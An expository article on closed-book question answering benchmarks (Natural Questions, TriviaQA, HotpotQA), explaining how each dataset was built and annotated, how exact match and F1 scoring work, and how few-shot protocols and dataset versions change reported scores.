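# Closed-Book Question Answering Benchmarks: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Their Few-Shot Protocols

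## Closed-book question answering and how a score is produced

Closed-book question answering tests how much factual knowledge a language model stores in its parameters, the numerical weights fixed by training. The model has to answer each question without a document, search engine or database. Testers often use questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Natural Questions takes its questions from Google searches, TriviaQA takes them from quiz websites, and HotpotQA uses questions that people wrote to require facts from more than one place. All three originally tested systems that read documents, and other researchers later reused the questions without the documents. A closed-book score, such as 32.6 on Natural Questions, depends on the facts stored in the model, how the tester asked the questions and how the tester marked the answers.

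### One question under three sets of rules

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) gives this example from Natural Questions: "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" The reference answer, the string that the benchmark counts as correct, is "Zone Improvement Plan".

In reading comprehension, the system gets a question and a passage that contains the answer, and it has to return the right words from the passage. Given an encyclopedia paragraph on American postal codes, for example, it could return "Zone Improvement Plan" and get full marks even if it had never processed the phrase before. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a large test of this kind, with more than 100,000 questions whose answers are all stretches of text from Wikipedia paragraphs.

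In open-book question answering, the system is not given a passage with the question, but it may search a collection such as Wikipedia, which Lee and colleagues split into more than 13 million blocks of text. It must find the relevant block itself, so it can fail by retrieving the wrong page as well as by misreading the right one.

In the closed-book test, the model receives only the nine words of the question, so it has to produce the answer, "Zone Improvement Plan", from its parameters. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) define the input as a question *q* and the output as a sequence of tokens *o* (words or pieces of words), which the tester compares with a reference answer *g*.

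Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, tested two models on Natural Questions with and without a passage to read, and counted the answers that matched a reference. Codex, an OpenAI model, scored 31.45% with no passage, 33.20% with the top passage from a standard keyword search, and 49.32% with the passage that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. UL2, a smaller Google model, scored 10.16%, 16.31% and 41.02% under the same conditions. The gap between the models shrank from 21 points with no passage to 8 points with the annotated one, which is roughly what we would expect if the closed-book test measures stored knowledge more than reading skill.

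### Where the closed-book test came from

The term "closed-book question answering" and the comparison to an exam come from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). The three researchers knew of only one earlier closed-book test of a language model, OpenAI's 2019 evaluation of GPT-2, which scored about 4% on Natural Questions.

Their model was T5, a Google system that learned mainly by filling in gaps: training removed stretches of text from web documents, and the model had to supply the missing words. Roberts and colleagues then fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on question-and-answer pairs from each benchmark. The question went in, and the literal text of the answer was the target. They ignored every document that came with the questions. Fine-tuning on pairs like these shows the model what an answer should look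 like, but for most test questions the fact itself has to come from the earlier training. (Some test questions do resemble training questions, which weakens this reasoning.)

The Natural Questions evaluation uses the reduced "open" version of the dataset, which keeps only questions with answers of at most five tokens and discards the Wikipedia pages. An answer is correct if it matches any annotator's answer. For example, "Who are the members of the Beatles?" has four answers in the data, and "Ringo Starr" alone is enough.

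The scores rose with the size of the model:

| Model | Parameters | Open Natural Questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 |
| T5-11B with extra training on masked names and dates | 11 billion | 34.8 |

Across four sizes of T5, a fiftyfold increase in parameters raised the Natural Questions score by 6.7 points. The TriviaQA score rose much more, from 29.1 to 50.1. The open-book system that Lee and colleagues had built the year before scored 33.3 on Natural Questions, so T5-11B came within a point of it without retrieval. REALM, a newer retrieval system, outscored both with 40.4.

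Before fine-tuning, the model in the last row of the table got additional training on Wikipedia sentences in which a single name or date had been blanked out, a method known as salient span masking. It gained 2.2 points, as much as it did from increasing its size from 3 to 11 billion parameters. When Roberts and colleagues blanked out random stretches of the same sentences instead, they saw no significant gain, so the text alone does not explain the improvement. A closed-book score cannot show whether the model learned new facts or became better at producing names and dates it already held.

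The first version of the paper gave different figures, 27.0 for T5-Base and 34.5 for T5-11B, and some later papers quote those.

### From fine-tuning to demonstrations

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. They put examples in the prompt instead. Each example, called a demonstration or shot, is a worked question-and-answer pair placed before the test question. A 5-shot test has five demonstrations, a one-shot test has one, and a zero-shot test has none, only an instruction or a bare question. Brown and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random from each benchmark's training set. GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens typically had room for 10 to 100 of them.

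Brown and colleagues described this as a stricter test than the one used for T5, since the model may neither consult documents nor train on the benchmark's own questions. GPT-3 scored 14.6% on Natural Questions with no demonstrations, 23.0% with one and 29.9% with many. The demonstrations are about other questions and seldom contain the fact that the test question asks for, so without them GPT-3 failed to answer about half of the questions it could answer with many. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions and answers differed in style from the model's training text.

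The effect is easiest to understand for a base model, a language model trained only to continue text and not yet to follow instructions. Given only our question about zip codes, such a model may well continue with another quiz question or several paragraphs of postal history, since a web page could reasonably continue either way. If the prompt first includes five short questions with short answers, a short answer is by far the most natural continuation.

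Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, note that a base model can have trouble working out the task from a short prompt, and that solved examples remove the ambiguity. Across 80 tasks in four languages, they found that 5-shot prompts tracked a model's progress during training more informatively than zero-shot prompts. *APTBench* (2025), a benchmark for base models, uses demonstrations because the output is otherwise too irregular for a program to extract the answer reliably. Models that follow instructions also tend to give answers that are too long for this kind of scoring. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) gives instruction-trained models two demonstrations just to keep their answers brief.

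### Exact match and F1

A program then scores the answer. The two usual measures come from Rajpurkar and colleagues, who defined them for reading comprehension.

Both begin by normalizing the prediction and the reference answer. The usual script converts text to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduces repeated spaces to one, so "The Zone Improvement Plan." and "zone improvement plan" become the same string.

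Exact match (EM) is then all or nothing:

EM = (questions whose normalized prediction equals a normalized reference answer) ÷ (all questions)

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For one prediction and one reference answer:

precision *P* = shared words ÷ words in the prediction

recall *R* = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If the two strings share no words, F1 is 0. Word order does not matter, and a word that occurs twice in both strings counts twice. If a question has several reference answers, the program takes the highest F1 among them. The reported score is the average over all questions. Scoring differs slightly between benchmarks. According to *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026), TriviaQA's scoring takes the best result over a list of aliases (other accepted names for the same answer), while HotpotQA's script has a special rule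 for yes-or-no answers.

Suppose a model answers the zip code question with "The Zone Improvement Plan, introduced in 1963." Normalization turns this into "zone improvement plan introduced in 1963", which has six words, while the reference answer has three. The strings differ, so EM is 0. All three reference words appear in the prediction, so *P* = 3/6 = 0.5, *R* = 3/3 = 1, and F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

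The model's answer was correct, but its EM score was 0. Its F1 score was 0.67, the same as for the wrong answer "Zip Improvement Plan", which shares two words with the three-word reference answer and so has precision and recall of 2/3.

People lose marks in the same way. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against those of others, they measured 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Those people were selecting text from a passage on the screen. A closed-book model has no passage to copy from, so its wording probably differs more from the reference answers. Roberts and colleagues read a sample of T5's answers that had been marked wrong and found that some were correct.

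### The choices behind one number

A tester has to make at least six decisions to produce a closed-book score. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on a family of base models, describes most of them and is a convenient example.

1. The question set. For Natural Questions, Meta used the 3,610 test questions of the open version. For TriviaQA it used a filtered development set, whereas GPT-3's testers had used an unfiltered test set. Sun and colleagues ran only the first 1,024 questions of TriviaQA and HotpotQA, to save computing. This matters, since T5's TriviaQA score differed clearly between two question sets.

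2. The demonstrations: how many, which ones, and in what order.

3. The wording of the prompt. Meta's begins with the line "Answer these questions:", and the letters Q and A mark off each question and answer.

4. Decoding, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into text. Meta used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations alive (four, in their case) and picks the best at the end. A tester can also sample at random, and then the answers may change from run to run. The limit on answer length belongs here too.

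5. Answer extraction, which decides what part of the output counts as the answer. Meta's rule stops at the first line break, final dot or comma. A rule that cuts at the first comma would turn our example into "The Zone Improvement Plan", and its EM would go from 0 to 1. The same rule would shorten "Washington, D.C." to "Washington", which might cost a mark.

6. The marking rule. Meta used exact match. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) counts a TriviaQA response as correct if any accepted alias appears anywhere in it, and a rule like that would pass our wordy answer without any cutting.

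*No Second Run* (2026) reduces the protocol for testing a base model to four choices, including the number of examples, the answer format and the matching method. None of these choices changes the model's parameters, so the score can change even when the model's knowledge does not.

Extraction rules and length limits can change a score greatly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had one model answer 1,319 school mathematics problems and applied three extraction rules to the same output. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number in the response, 87.87% when it required a particular marker before the answer, and 54.59% when it searched more loosely for telltale phrases. In another experiment, raising only the maximum response length from 8 to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy from 0.08% to 93.18%. A length limit matters much less for a two-word trivia answer than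 for mathematics, where the answer comes at the end of a long solution. The extraction result is more relevant to closed-book question answering, where the answer also has to be separated from whatever else the model writes.

Such choices can change how models rank against each other as well as how high they score. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models under two reasonable-looking setups, both 5-shot, and the models' order largely reversed from one to the other. The training corpus that looked best under one setup looked worst under the other. These were classification tasks and the setups differed in several respects, so the effect may be a different size for factual questions.

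## Natural Questions: search queries with long and short answers

The 3,610 questions that Meta used to test LLaMA come from a much larger dataset that Google built for a different test. In that test, as Google describes it, a system has to read an entire Wikipedia article that may not contain the answer to a real user's question. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Natural Questions* how they collected the questions and answers. Closed-book testers omit the articles but still grade models against answers that Google's annotators chose while reading an article.

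### From search queries to questions

Kwiatkowski and colleagues started with anonymized queries that several people had sent to Google within a short period. They kept queries of eight words or more, because longer queries are more complex and therefore a harder test of language understanding.

A long query is not necessarily a question, so the researchers also filtered by grammar. One filter accepted queries that begin with "who", "when" or "where" and continue with certain verbs, such as "where does the nature conservancy get its funding". Another accepted "who" followed directly by most other verbs, as in "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s". Three looser filters matched combinations of names, general nouns and other parts of speech, and accepted some queries that are not grammatical questions, such as "american comedian on have i got news for you". The researchers checked by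 hand and found that the filters accepted most of the questions, except those beginning with "how to".

They then ran each query through Google's search engine and discarded it if no Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results. They paired each remaining query with the highest-ranking Wikipedia page. These pages are long. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) counted an average of 131 paragraphs per question in the training data, compared with one in SQuAD.

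### Three decisions by one annotator

About 50 annotators labeled the pairs, spending an average of 80 seconds on each. A single annotator made all three decisions about each question.

The annotator first decided whether the question was good, meaning that it asked for a fact and could be answered with an entity or an explanation. Bad questions included those that were ambiguous or incomprehensible, asked for opinions, or rested on a clearly false assumption. The annotator had to judge this from the question alone, before seeing the Wikipedia page.

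For a good question, the annotator then looked on the page for a long answer, which was the first paragraph, table, list or list item that contained everything needed to infer the answer. If there was one, the annotator looked inside it for a short answer, usually a name, a date or another entity. The annotator could select several entities, choose "yes" or "no", or record that no short answer was possible.

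For the query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph on Booth's looks and acting, and the short answer is "jet-black". For "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", the long answer is a paragraph explaining that the setting suspends radio transmission, and the short answer is "no". For "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", the annotator selected a paragraph about royal signatures but no short answer, since the question needs an explanation.

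Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the share of training questions that ended in each result:

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Bad question | 14% |
| Good question, but no answer marked on the page | 37% |
| Long answer only | 13% |
| Long answer and short answer | 35% |
| Long answer and "yes" or "no" | 1% |

49% of the questions have a long answer, and 36% have a short answer or a yes/no answer. Of the long answers, 73% are paragraphs and 19% are whole tables. The rest are lists, list items and table rows.

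The "no answer" group includes some questions that the page does answer. Annotators could select only one paragraph, table or list, so they had to mark "no answer" if the necessary information was spread across several paragraphs. One example is "how many states in india have at least one international border", which a reader could answer by combining facts from different parts of the page.

Asai and Choi checked how common this was. They took 450 development questions for which every annotator had found no answer, and looked for the reason:

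| Reason | Share of the 450 |
|---|---|
| Question too vague or ill-formed | 38% |
| Factual question, answer not on the page | 25% |
| Question needing a longer explanation that no single paragraph gave | 20% |
| Answer on the page, but the annotators missed it | 8% |
| Question needing facts from several paragraphs or articles | 6% |
| False assumption in the question | 3% |

The one-paragraph rule therefore excluded few questions that needed several facts, mainly because people seldom typed such questions into Google. It had more effect on questions that needed an explanation. The 25% in the second row mostly reflect the choice of Wikipedia, since Asai and Choi found answers to about three quarters of them on other websites. Annotators could also be wrong when they were unanimous. They all missed the answer to "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day", Vivica A. Fox, although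 it was on the page.

### Five annotators and the two-vote rule

The public release has 307,373 training questions and 7,830 development questions. Google kept another 7,842 test questions hidden. Each training question has one annotation, while each development and test question has five, all from different people, because careful annotators often disagree.

To measure the disagreement, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate each of 302 questions. The most extreme case was "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", which received 11 distinct answers, all correct. Six people chose "to the lungs", four chose "the lungs" and four chose "lungs". Others chose anatomical detail, such as a long phrase about the pulmonary valve and arteries, and five decided no short answer was adequate. The normalization step described earlier would make "the lungs" and "lungs" identical,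 but "to the lungs" would still differ.

This question was unusual. On average, the most popular short answer to a question accounted for 64% of the short answers people gave, and the top three for 90%. People agreed more on long answers, where the most popular choice accounted for 83%.

The original scoring rule takes this disagreement into account. Let *g* be the number of annotators, out of five, who marked a long answer.

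- If *g* is 2 or more, the system has to return a long answer that at least one of the five selected.
- If *g* is 0 or 1, the system has to return no answer.

The same rule applies to short answers, with *g* counting the people who gave one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues then calculate

precision = correct answers ÷ all answers the system returned

recall = correct answers ÷ questions where *g* is at least 2

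and combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean. The formula is the same as for the F1 described earlier, but that one counts shared words within a single answer, while this one counts whole questions.

Suppose that 50 of 100 questions have an answer by the two-vote rule. A system that answers 40 questions and gets 30 right has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of about 67. If it answers all 100 and gets 40 right, its recall rises to 80%, but its precision drops to 40% and its F1 to about 53, because it also answers the 50 questions that have no answer.

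The two-vote threshold is based partly on a check by four experts who had written the annotation guidelines. They judged 139 sampled long answers as correct, correct but debatable, or wrong. An answer was debatable if one reasonable person could accept it and another could object. For example, Yuri Gagarin was probably the first person to see Earth from space, but the experts were not certain that his spacecraft had a window. The experts accepted 114 of the 122 answers to questions where at least 40% of the 25 annotators (equivalent to two out of five) had marked some long answer, but only 11 of the other 17.

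Short answers were less reliable. The experts judged 51% of them correct, 33% debatable and 16% wrong, where "wrong" meant that the page gave no convincing evidence for the answer. Each training question has only one annotator, so there is no second answer to correct a mistake. This also affects few-shot tests, which often take their demonstrations from the training questions. If the 16% also holds in the open version, a prompt with 64 demonstrations would contain about ten answers that the experts would have judged wrong.

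Kwiatkowski and colleagues also used the 25 annotations to estimate human performance. One person's answers, scored against five other people's annotations, reached an F1 of 57.5 on short answers and 73.4 on long ones. They then pooled the other 20 annotations and took the most popular answer, or no answer if too few of the 20 people had given one. This raised F1 to 75.7 on short answers and 87.2 on long ones. Pooling removes individual quirks, and a model trained on thousands of annotations can similarly learn the majority's habits, so it can score higher than a single annotator without being a better reader.

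By January 2021 this had happened. Asai and Choi report a short-answer F1 of 59.3 for RikiNet and 57.4 for ETC, two of the best reading systems of the time. When they told ETC in advance whether each question had a short answer, a long answer only or no answer, its long-answer F1 rose from 75.8 to 84.6, so a large part of the difficulty was deciding whether to answer.

These human scores are a poor baseline for closed-book results because the annotators had the page open and their F1 depends on knowing when to leave a question unanswered. A language model with a closed-book exact match of 58% would therefore not have matched human performance on any task that Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured.

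### How Lee and colleagues made the open version

Lee and colleagues wanted questions for a system that searches all of Wikipedia, so they discarded the page supplied with each question. They kept only the questions with a short answer and removed answers of more than five tokens. This limit keeps "jet-black" but excludes the phrase about the pulmonary valve. They set it because answers with many tokens tend to be snippets cut from a page, while those with few are more likely to be the standard name for something.

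Google's test questions were hidden, which left Lee and colleagues without a test set. They used the original development questions for testing and held back a tenth of the training questions for development:

| | Original dataset | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 307,373 | 79,168 |
| Development | 7,830 | 8,757, from the original training set |
| Test | 7,842, hidden | 3,610, from the original development set |

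Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for nq_open*, which documents the copy that many researchers download, lists 87,925 training questions and 3,610 "validation" questions. The training questions are Lee and colleagues' training and development sets combined, and the validation questions are their test set. So a paper that reports a validation score on the open version has usually used the same questions as a paper that reports a test score.

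The open version keeps 46% of the original development questions but only 29% of the training questions. This is probably because each development question had five annotators and each training question had one, and five people are more likely to produce at least one usable short answer. The open version is about 7 megabytes, while the original is 42 gigabytes, according to Google, because it includes the HTML of every Wikipedia page.

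In the open version, each item is a question and a list of acceptable answers. This format works badly when the question asks for a list. Hugging Face's sample item is "names of the metropolitan municipalities in south africa", which has seven acceptable answers, one for each municipality. As with the Beatles question, a model gets full marks for giving just one name. A model that lists all seven scores zero, because the full list doesn't match any of the seven strings.

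The score still depends on the five annotators, since their answers make up the list of accepted answers. When 25 people annotated "who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo", 22 of them gave a short answer, but only three chose "The Imperial Family", which the experts considered correct. On a question like this, a closed-book model that gives that answer is scored as correct only if one of the five annotators selected the same words.

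### What disappeared with the page

The biggest loss in the open version is the option of giving no answer, which was the right response to about half of the original questions. Every question now has an answer, and under exact match abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong guess, so guessing cannot lower a model's score. In the original scoring, a wrong guess lowered precision. The open version therefore no longer tests whether a model can recognize when to give no answer, which was among the hardest parts of the task according to Asai and Choi's evidence.

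The removed questions also differed from those that were kept. Asai and Choi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether it had an answer. It was right 72.7% of the time, against 58.9% for always choosing the more common label. Queries such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world" were easy to recognize as unanswerable because a single paragraph seldom contains such a ranking. Removing these questions made the set less representative of the queries Google receives.

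The closed-book version also omits the long answers and the questions that require a long answer, such as the one about Queen Elizabeth's signature. The original files still contain the long answers, and researchers can put them into demonstrations.

The Wikipedia page shown to annotators also determined how an ambiguous question was interpreted. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) discusses one such question, whose page happened to be about the US men's national ice hockey team. The choice of meaning was more or less arbitrary, and the question remained ambiguous for anyone without the page. The paper argues that the open version omits the page but "opaquely relies on it for the gold answers" (the reference answers). A closed-book model therefore has to guess which page the annotators were reading.

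About half of the questions are ambiguous, according to *AmbigQA* (2020), a study based on the open version, even though annotators had instructions to reject ambiguous questions. Some answers have also gone out of date. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), which reused about 1,700 questions from *AmbigQA*'s collection, set aside 321 questions whose answers change over time and then corrected 73 wrong or outdated answers.

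### What is left to measure

In the closed-book setting, Natural Questions tests whether a model can recall facts that people look up. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of question-answering datasets, distinguishes information-seeking questions, which people ask because they want to know something, from probing questions, which test what someone else knows or understands. The questions in Natural Questions were originally information-seeking, but they become probing questions in a closed-book test because the tester already has the answers.

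The way people originally asked the questions still matters. Lee and colleagues compared five datasets by whether the question writer knew the answer, which was true in TriviaQA and SQuAD but not in Natural Questions. They argue that writers who know the answer tend to include many hints that someone searching for it would not. For example, someone who wants to know what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for can't mention postal zones or improvement plans.

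Their search experiments fit this explanation. They compared a keyword search, which looks for passages that share words with the question, with a retriever that had learned to match questions and passages by meaning. On all three sets of questions from people who did not know the answer, scores were 7 to 19 points higher with the learned retriever, including 33.3 against 26.5 on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA the keyword search was slightly better, with 47.1 against 45.0, presumably because trivia questions share more words with the passages that answer them. These results are about search, so they are only indirect evidence for closed-book testing, but extra detail in a question may well help a model recall a fact much as it helps a search engine find a page.

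Lee and colleagues also point out a bias in the answers. People who do not know the answer to a question cannot supply one, so annotators had to find it afterwards with a search engine. This tilts the dataset towards facts that Google could locate on Wikipedia. That probably helps language models, because most are trained on text that includes Wikipedia, and facts that are easy to find there tend to appear on other sites too.

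The facts also lean towards sports and popular culture. Many of the questions that Kwiatkowski and colleagues list are about entertainment, such as "how many episodes in season 2 breaking bad", "who is the voice of tony the tiger" and "when does season 15 of ncis come out". Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, describe a contest between question-answering systems and human trivia players. They chose questions for the human players on a broader range of topics, including history, literature and philosophy, which left a smaller share of sports and popular culture than Natural Questions normally has. A model that knows a lot about chemistry or law could therefore gain little from it on Natural Questions.

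Requiring several people to send the same query within a short period probably also favored current events. Television seasons, elections and sports results attract many searches at once, and their answers often change. Google collected the queries in 2017 and 2018. For their competition, Min and colleagues made new development and test sets in the same way, but annotators labeled the answers in early 2019. The existing systems did slightly worse on these sets, which Min and colleagues attributed to the change of date. REALM, the retrieval system that scored 40.4 on the 3,610 questions, scored 35.9 on the new test set. A difference of a few months in the data may thus have lowered REALM's score by more than T5's score rose when it grew from 3 to 11 billion parameters.

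The 3,610 questions are still in use. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how context and wording affect which facts language models can recall, took 250 of its 1,500 questions from this set.

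## TriviaQA: quiz questions with evidence gathered afterwards

For Natural Questions, Google's annotators started with a question and had to find the answer on a Wikipedia page. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) instead built *TriviaQA* by taking questions and answers from quiz websites and then searching for documents that might support the answers. Documents collected in this order are called retrospective evidence. A closed-book test discards the documents, but the search for them still affects the score because it determined which questions went into which version of the dataset. The same model can score about ten points higher on one version than on another.

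### Questions first, documents second

Joshi and colleagues collected question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They removed questions with fewer than four tokens, which were mostly too simple or too vague. They then looked for evidence in two places.

One source of evidence was the web. They sent each question to the Bing search engine, without the answer to avoid biasing the results, and collected the top 50 links. They removed the quiz websites they had used and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address, presumably because such a page might repeat the question. They then downloaded the top ten remaining pages.

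The other source of evidence was Wikipedia. Joshi and colleagues used TAGME, a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles, to identify the people, places and things mentioned in each question. They then added the articles about them.

Finally, they discarded every document that did not contain the answer string. This left 95,956 questions with at least one document each, and 662,659 documents averaging 2,895 words.

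The advantage of gathering the evidence afterwards is that the question writers never saw the documents. SQuAD's question writers had a paragraph in front of them and tended to reuse its words. When Joshi and colleagues compared 100 TriviaQA questions with their Wikipedia evidence, 69% had a different structure from the sentence that answered them, and 41% required matching synonyms.

The disadvantage is that TriviaQA, unlike Natural Questions, has no annotations marking the paragraph that supports each answer. This matters even for some closed-book tests. Sun and colleagues wanted demonstrations that give a relevant passage before the answer. They could use the long answers in Natural Questions, but they saw no obvious way to get similar passages from TriviaQA's documents, so they wrote passages by hand, based on Wikipedia, for five training questions.

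### Documents that contain the answer without supporting it

Joshi and colleagues assumed that a document containing the answer string supports the answer, because a program can easily check whether a document contains the words "The Guns of Navarone" but can't easily check whether it answers the question. This assumption, called distant supervision, lets researchers train a reading system on hundreds of thousands of documents that no person has checked.

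One example question in the TriviaQA paper is which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean Sea during World War II. One passage supports the answer because it includes the fact that the failed campaign inspired a 1957 novel, *The Guns of Navarone*, and a successful 1961 film of the same name. Another passage only describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 British-American war film directed by J. Lee Thompson. It passes the filter because it contains the right string, but it doesn't mention the campaign.

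Short, common answers make such accidents more likely. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question that asks how many districts there are in Alabama, to which the answer is "seven". A sentence about the state's seven congressional districts supports that answer, but a program would also accept a sentence that lists Alabama among seven states with a certain tax on food.

To find out how often the assumption holds, Joshi and colleagues had a person try to answer 986 questions from the Wikipedia documents and 1,345 from the web documents. The person answered only if the documents contained the minimum facts needed. The evidence was sufficient for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions. For the rest, about a fifth to a quarter, the documents contained the answer but not enough information to infer it.

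The questions that this person answered correctly became the "verified" subset, which has 881 questions for Wikipedia and 1,055 for the web, somewhat more than the percentages imply. When testing was limited to verified questions, the exact match of BiDAF, a leading reading system of the time, rose from 40.3 to 44.9 with Wikipedia documents and from 40.7 to 49.5 with web documents, so some of its apparent reading errors were probably due to missing evidence.

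Missing evidence harms a closed-book test much less. A quiz writer supplied the answer about the film, and it is correct whichever passage the search found. In Natural Questions, an annotator who misread the page could introduce a wrong reference answer. Quiz writers also make mistakes. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 questions that BiDAF got wrong and found that three had incorrect reference answers.

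### Several clues to one answer

Quiz writers write questions to entertain people and already know the answers. The average TriviaQA question has 14 words, compared with nine in our zip code example. Joshi and colleagues examined 200 questions and found that 73.5% named a narrow category for the answer, such as "fragrant essential oil", and that 34% mentioned a time.

Many questions also contain more clues than a person needs. One asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organized their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. Someone who knows only that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City can still answer it. Joshi and colleagues used this example to explain why their annotator could answer a question from a document that covered only some of its clues.

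The same reasoning applies to a model without documents. Suppose it has a 40% chance of recalling Brigham Young from each of the three clues, and these chances are independent. It would answer correctly 40% of the time with one clue, but 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% with all three. The real gain must be smaller, because a model that doesn't know one fact about Young is less likely to know the others. Still, the model has only one chance with a typical search query, such as "who founded salt lake city".

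A clue can also hint at the form of the answer. Lee and colleagues quote a question about what L. Frank Baum, "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz", called his home in Hollywood. The answer is "Ozcot".

Large models score much higher on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA and 14.6% on Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues suggested that Natural Questions requires very fine-grained knowledge of Wikipedia, which may exceed what GPT-3 could store. TriviaQA's lists of accepted aliases probably also raise scores.

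For small models, however, TriviaQA is no easier. Roberts and colleagues found that T5-Base, with 220 million parameters, scored 25.9 on Natural Questions and 23.8 on TriviaQA's development set, while T5-11B scored 32.6 and 42.3. This may be because extra clues help only if the model has stored the facts they refer to, and a small model has stored few.

There is also evidence against the idea that clues help. *Entities as Experts* (2020) compares T5-11B with EaE, a much smaller closed-book model that has a separate memory entry for each of a million Wikipedia entities and looks up the names it recognizes in a question. Both models did worse on long TriviaQA questions than on short ones, whereas a system that searched for documents did not. The accuracy of BiDAF, which reads documents, also fell with length, from 50% on questions of up to five words to 32% on questions of 20 words or more.

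These comparisons are between different questions, though, and a long question may ask about something more obscure or be harder to parse. To measure the effect of a clue, a researcher would have to ask the same question with and without it.

As the number of names in a question rose, T5's accuracy fell but EaE's improved. For example, one question asks which *Doctor Who* villain Roger Delgado, Anthony Ainley and Eric Roberts have all played. EaE correctly answered "The Master", which it could have reached through any of the three actors. T5 answered "mr. daleks", apparently a name it had made up from another *Doctor Who* villain. So additional clues seem to help only models that can use them.

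### The versions of TriviaQA

Besides the 95,956 questions with documents, Joshi and colleagues released an "unfiltered" version with 110,495. It includes the questions for which no document contained the answer, about 13% of the total. The filtered questions are further divided by the source of their documents:

| Version | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 76,496 | 9,951 | 9,509 |
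| Wikipedia | 61,888 | 7,993 | 7,701 |
| Web, verified | none | 322 | 733 |
| Wikipedia, verified | none | 297 | 584 |
| Unfiltered | 87,622 | 11,313 | hidden |

The three web sets add up to exactly 95,956, so every question in the Wikipedia version must also be in the web version. The original scoring for the web version treats each document as a separate test item, so a question with six documents counts six times, while each question in the Wikipedia version counts once.

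Lee and colleagues chose the unfiltered version for their retrieval system and discarded its evidence documents. They used the 11,313 original development questions as their test set, as they had with Natural Questions. Later papers that adopted this arrangement for open-book systems include *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) and *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021). Most closed-book tests now use the same questions.

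Some researchers used other versions of the dataset. *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) uses "TriviaQA-Open", which is based on the filtered questions. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) describes a closed-book test with 138,384 training questions and 17,944 test questions. These are the sums of the web and Wikipedia figures in the table, so thousands of the questions are probably duplicates. The researchers split the 17,944 test questions into one part for choosing settings and another for the final test. Unless they removed the duplicates first, some questions could be in both parts.

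### The same model on two versions

Roberts and colleagues tested T5 on both the unfiltered development set and the Wikipedia test set. The test set's reference answers are hidden, so they submitted the model's answers to the official leaderboard. They urged other researchers to do the same, because repeated testing on a public set can lead people to tune their models to it.

T5-11B with extra training on masked names and dates scored 51.0 on the unfiltered development set and 60.5 on the Wikipedia test set. Every other T5 model also scored 5 to 10 points higher on the Wikipedia set. The rise from 29.1 to 50.1 with model size mentioned earlier was measured on the Wikipedia set. On the unfiltered set, the same models' scores rose from 23.8 to 42.3.

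Chance can't explain gaps of this size, since with 7,701 test questions it would normally change a score by only about one point.

Another possible cause is additional training. According to *Entities as Experts*, Roberts and colleagues retrained T5 on the training and development questions together before the Wikipedia test. But EaE scored 43.2 on the unfiltered development set and 53.4 on the Wikipedia test set without this extra training, so the additional questions cannot be the main cause.

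The selection of questions is a more likely cause. The Wikipedia version includes a question only if an article about something the question mentions also contains the answer. This favors facts that Wikipedia states, and T5's training data included many Wikipedia articles. *Entities as Experts* also found that models did better when the answer was an entity that Wikipedia mentions often.

A rough calculation shows that selection could account for the whole gap. The Wikipedia version has 7,993 development questions, which is 71% of the 11,313 in the unfiltered set. Suppose that T5-11B with extra training gets 60.5% of these right, as it did on the Wikipedia test set, and call its score on the remaining 29% *x*. Its overall score of 51.0 then requires

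0.71 × 60.5 + 0.29 × *x* ≈ 51.0

which gives *x* ≈ 28. It is quite plausible that the model would do less than half as well on questions for which the search found no suitable Wikipedia article.

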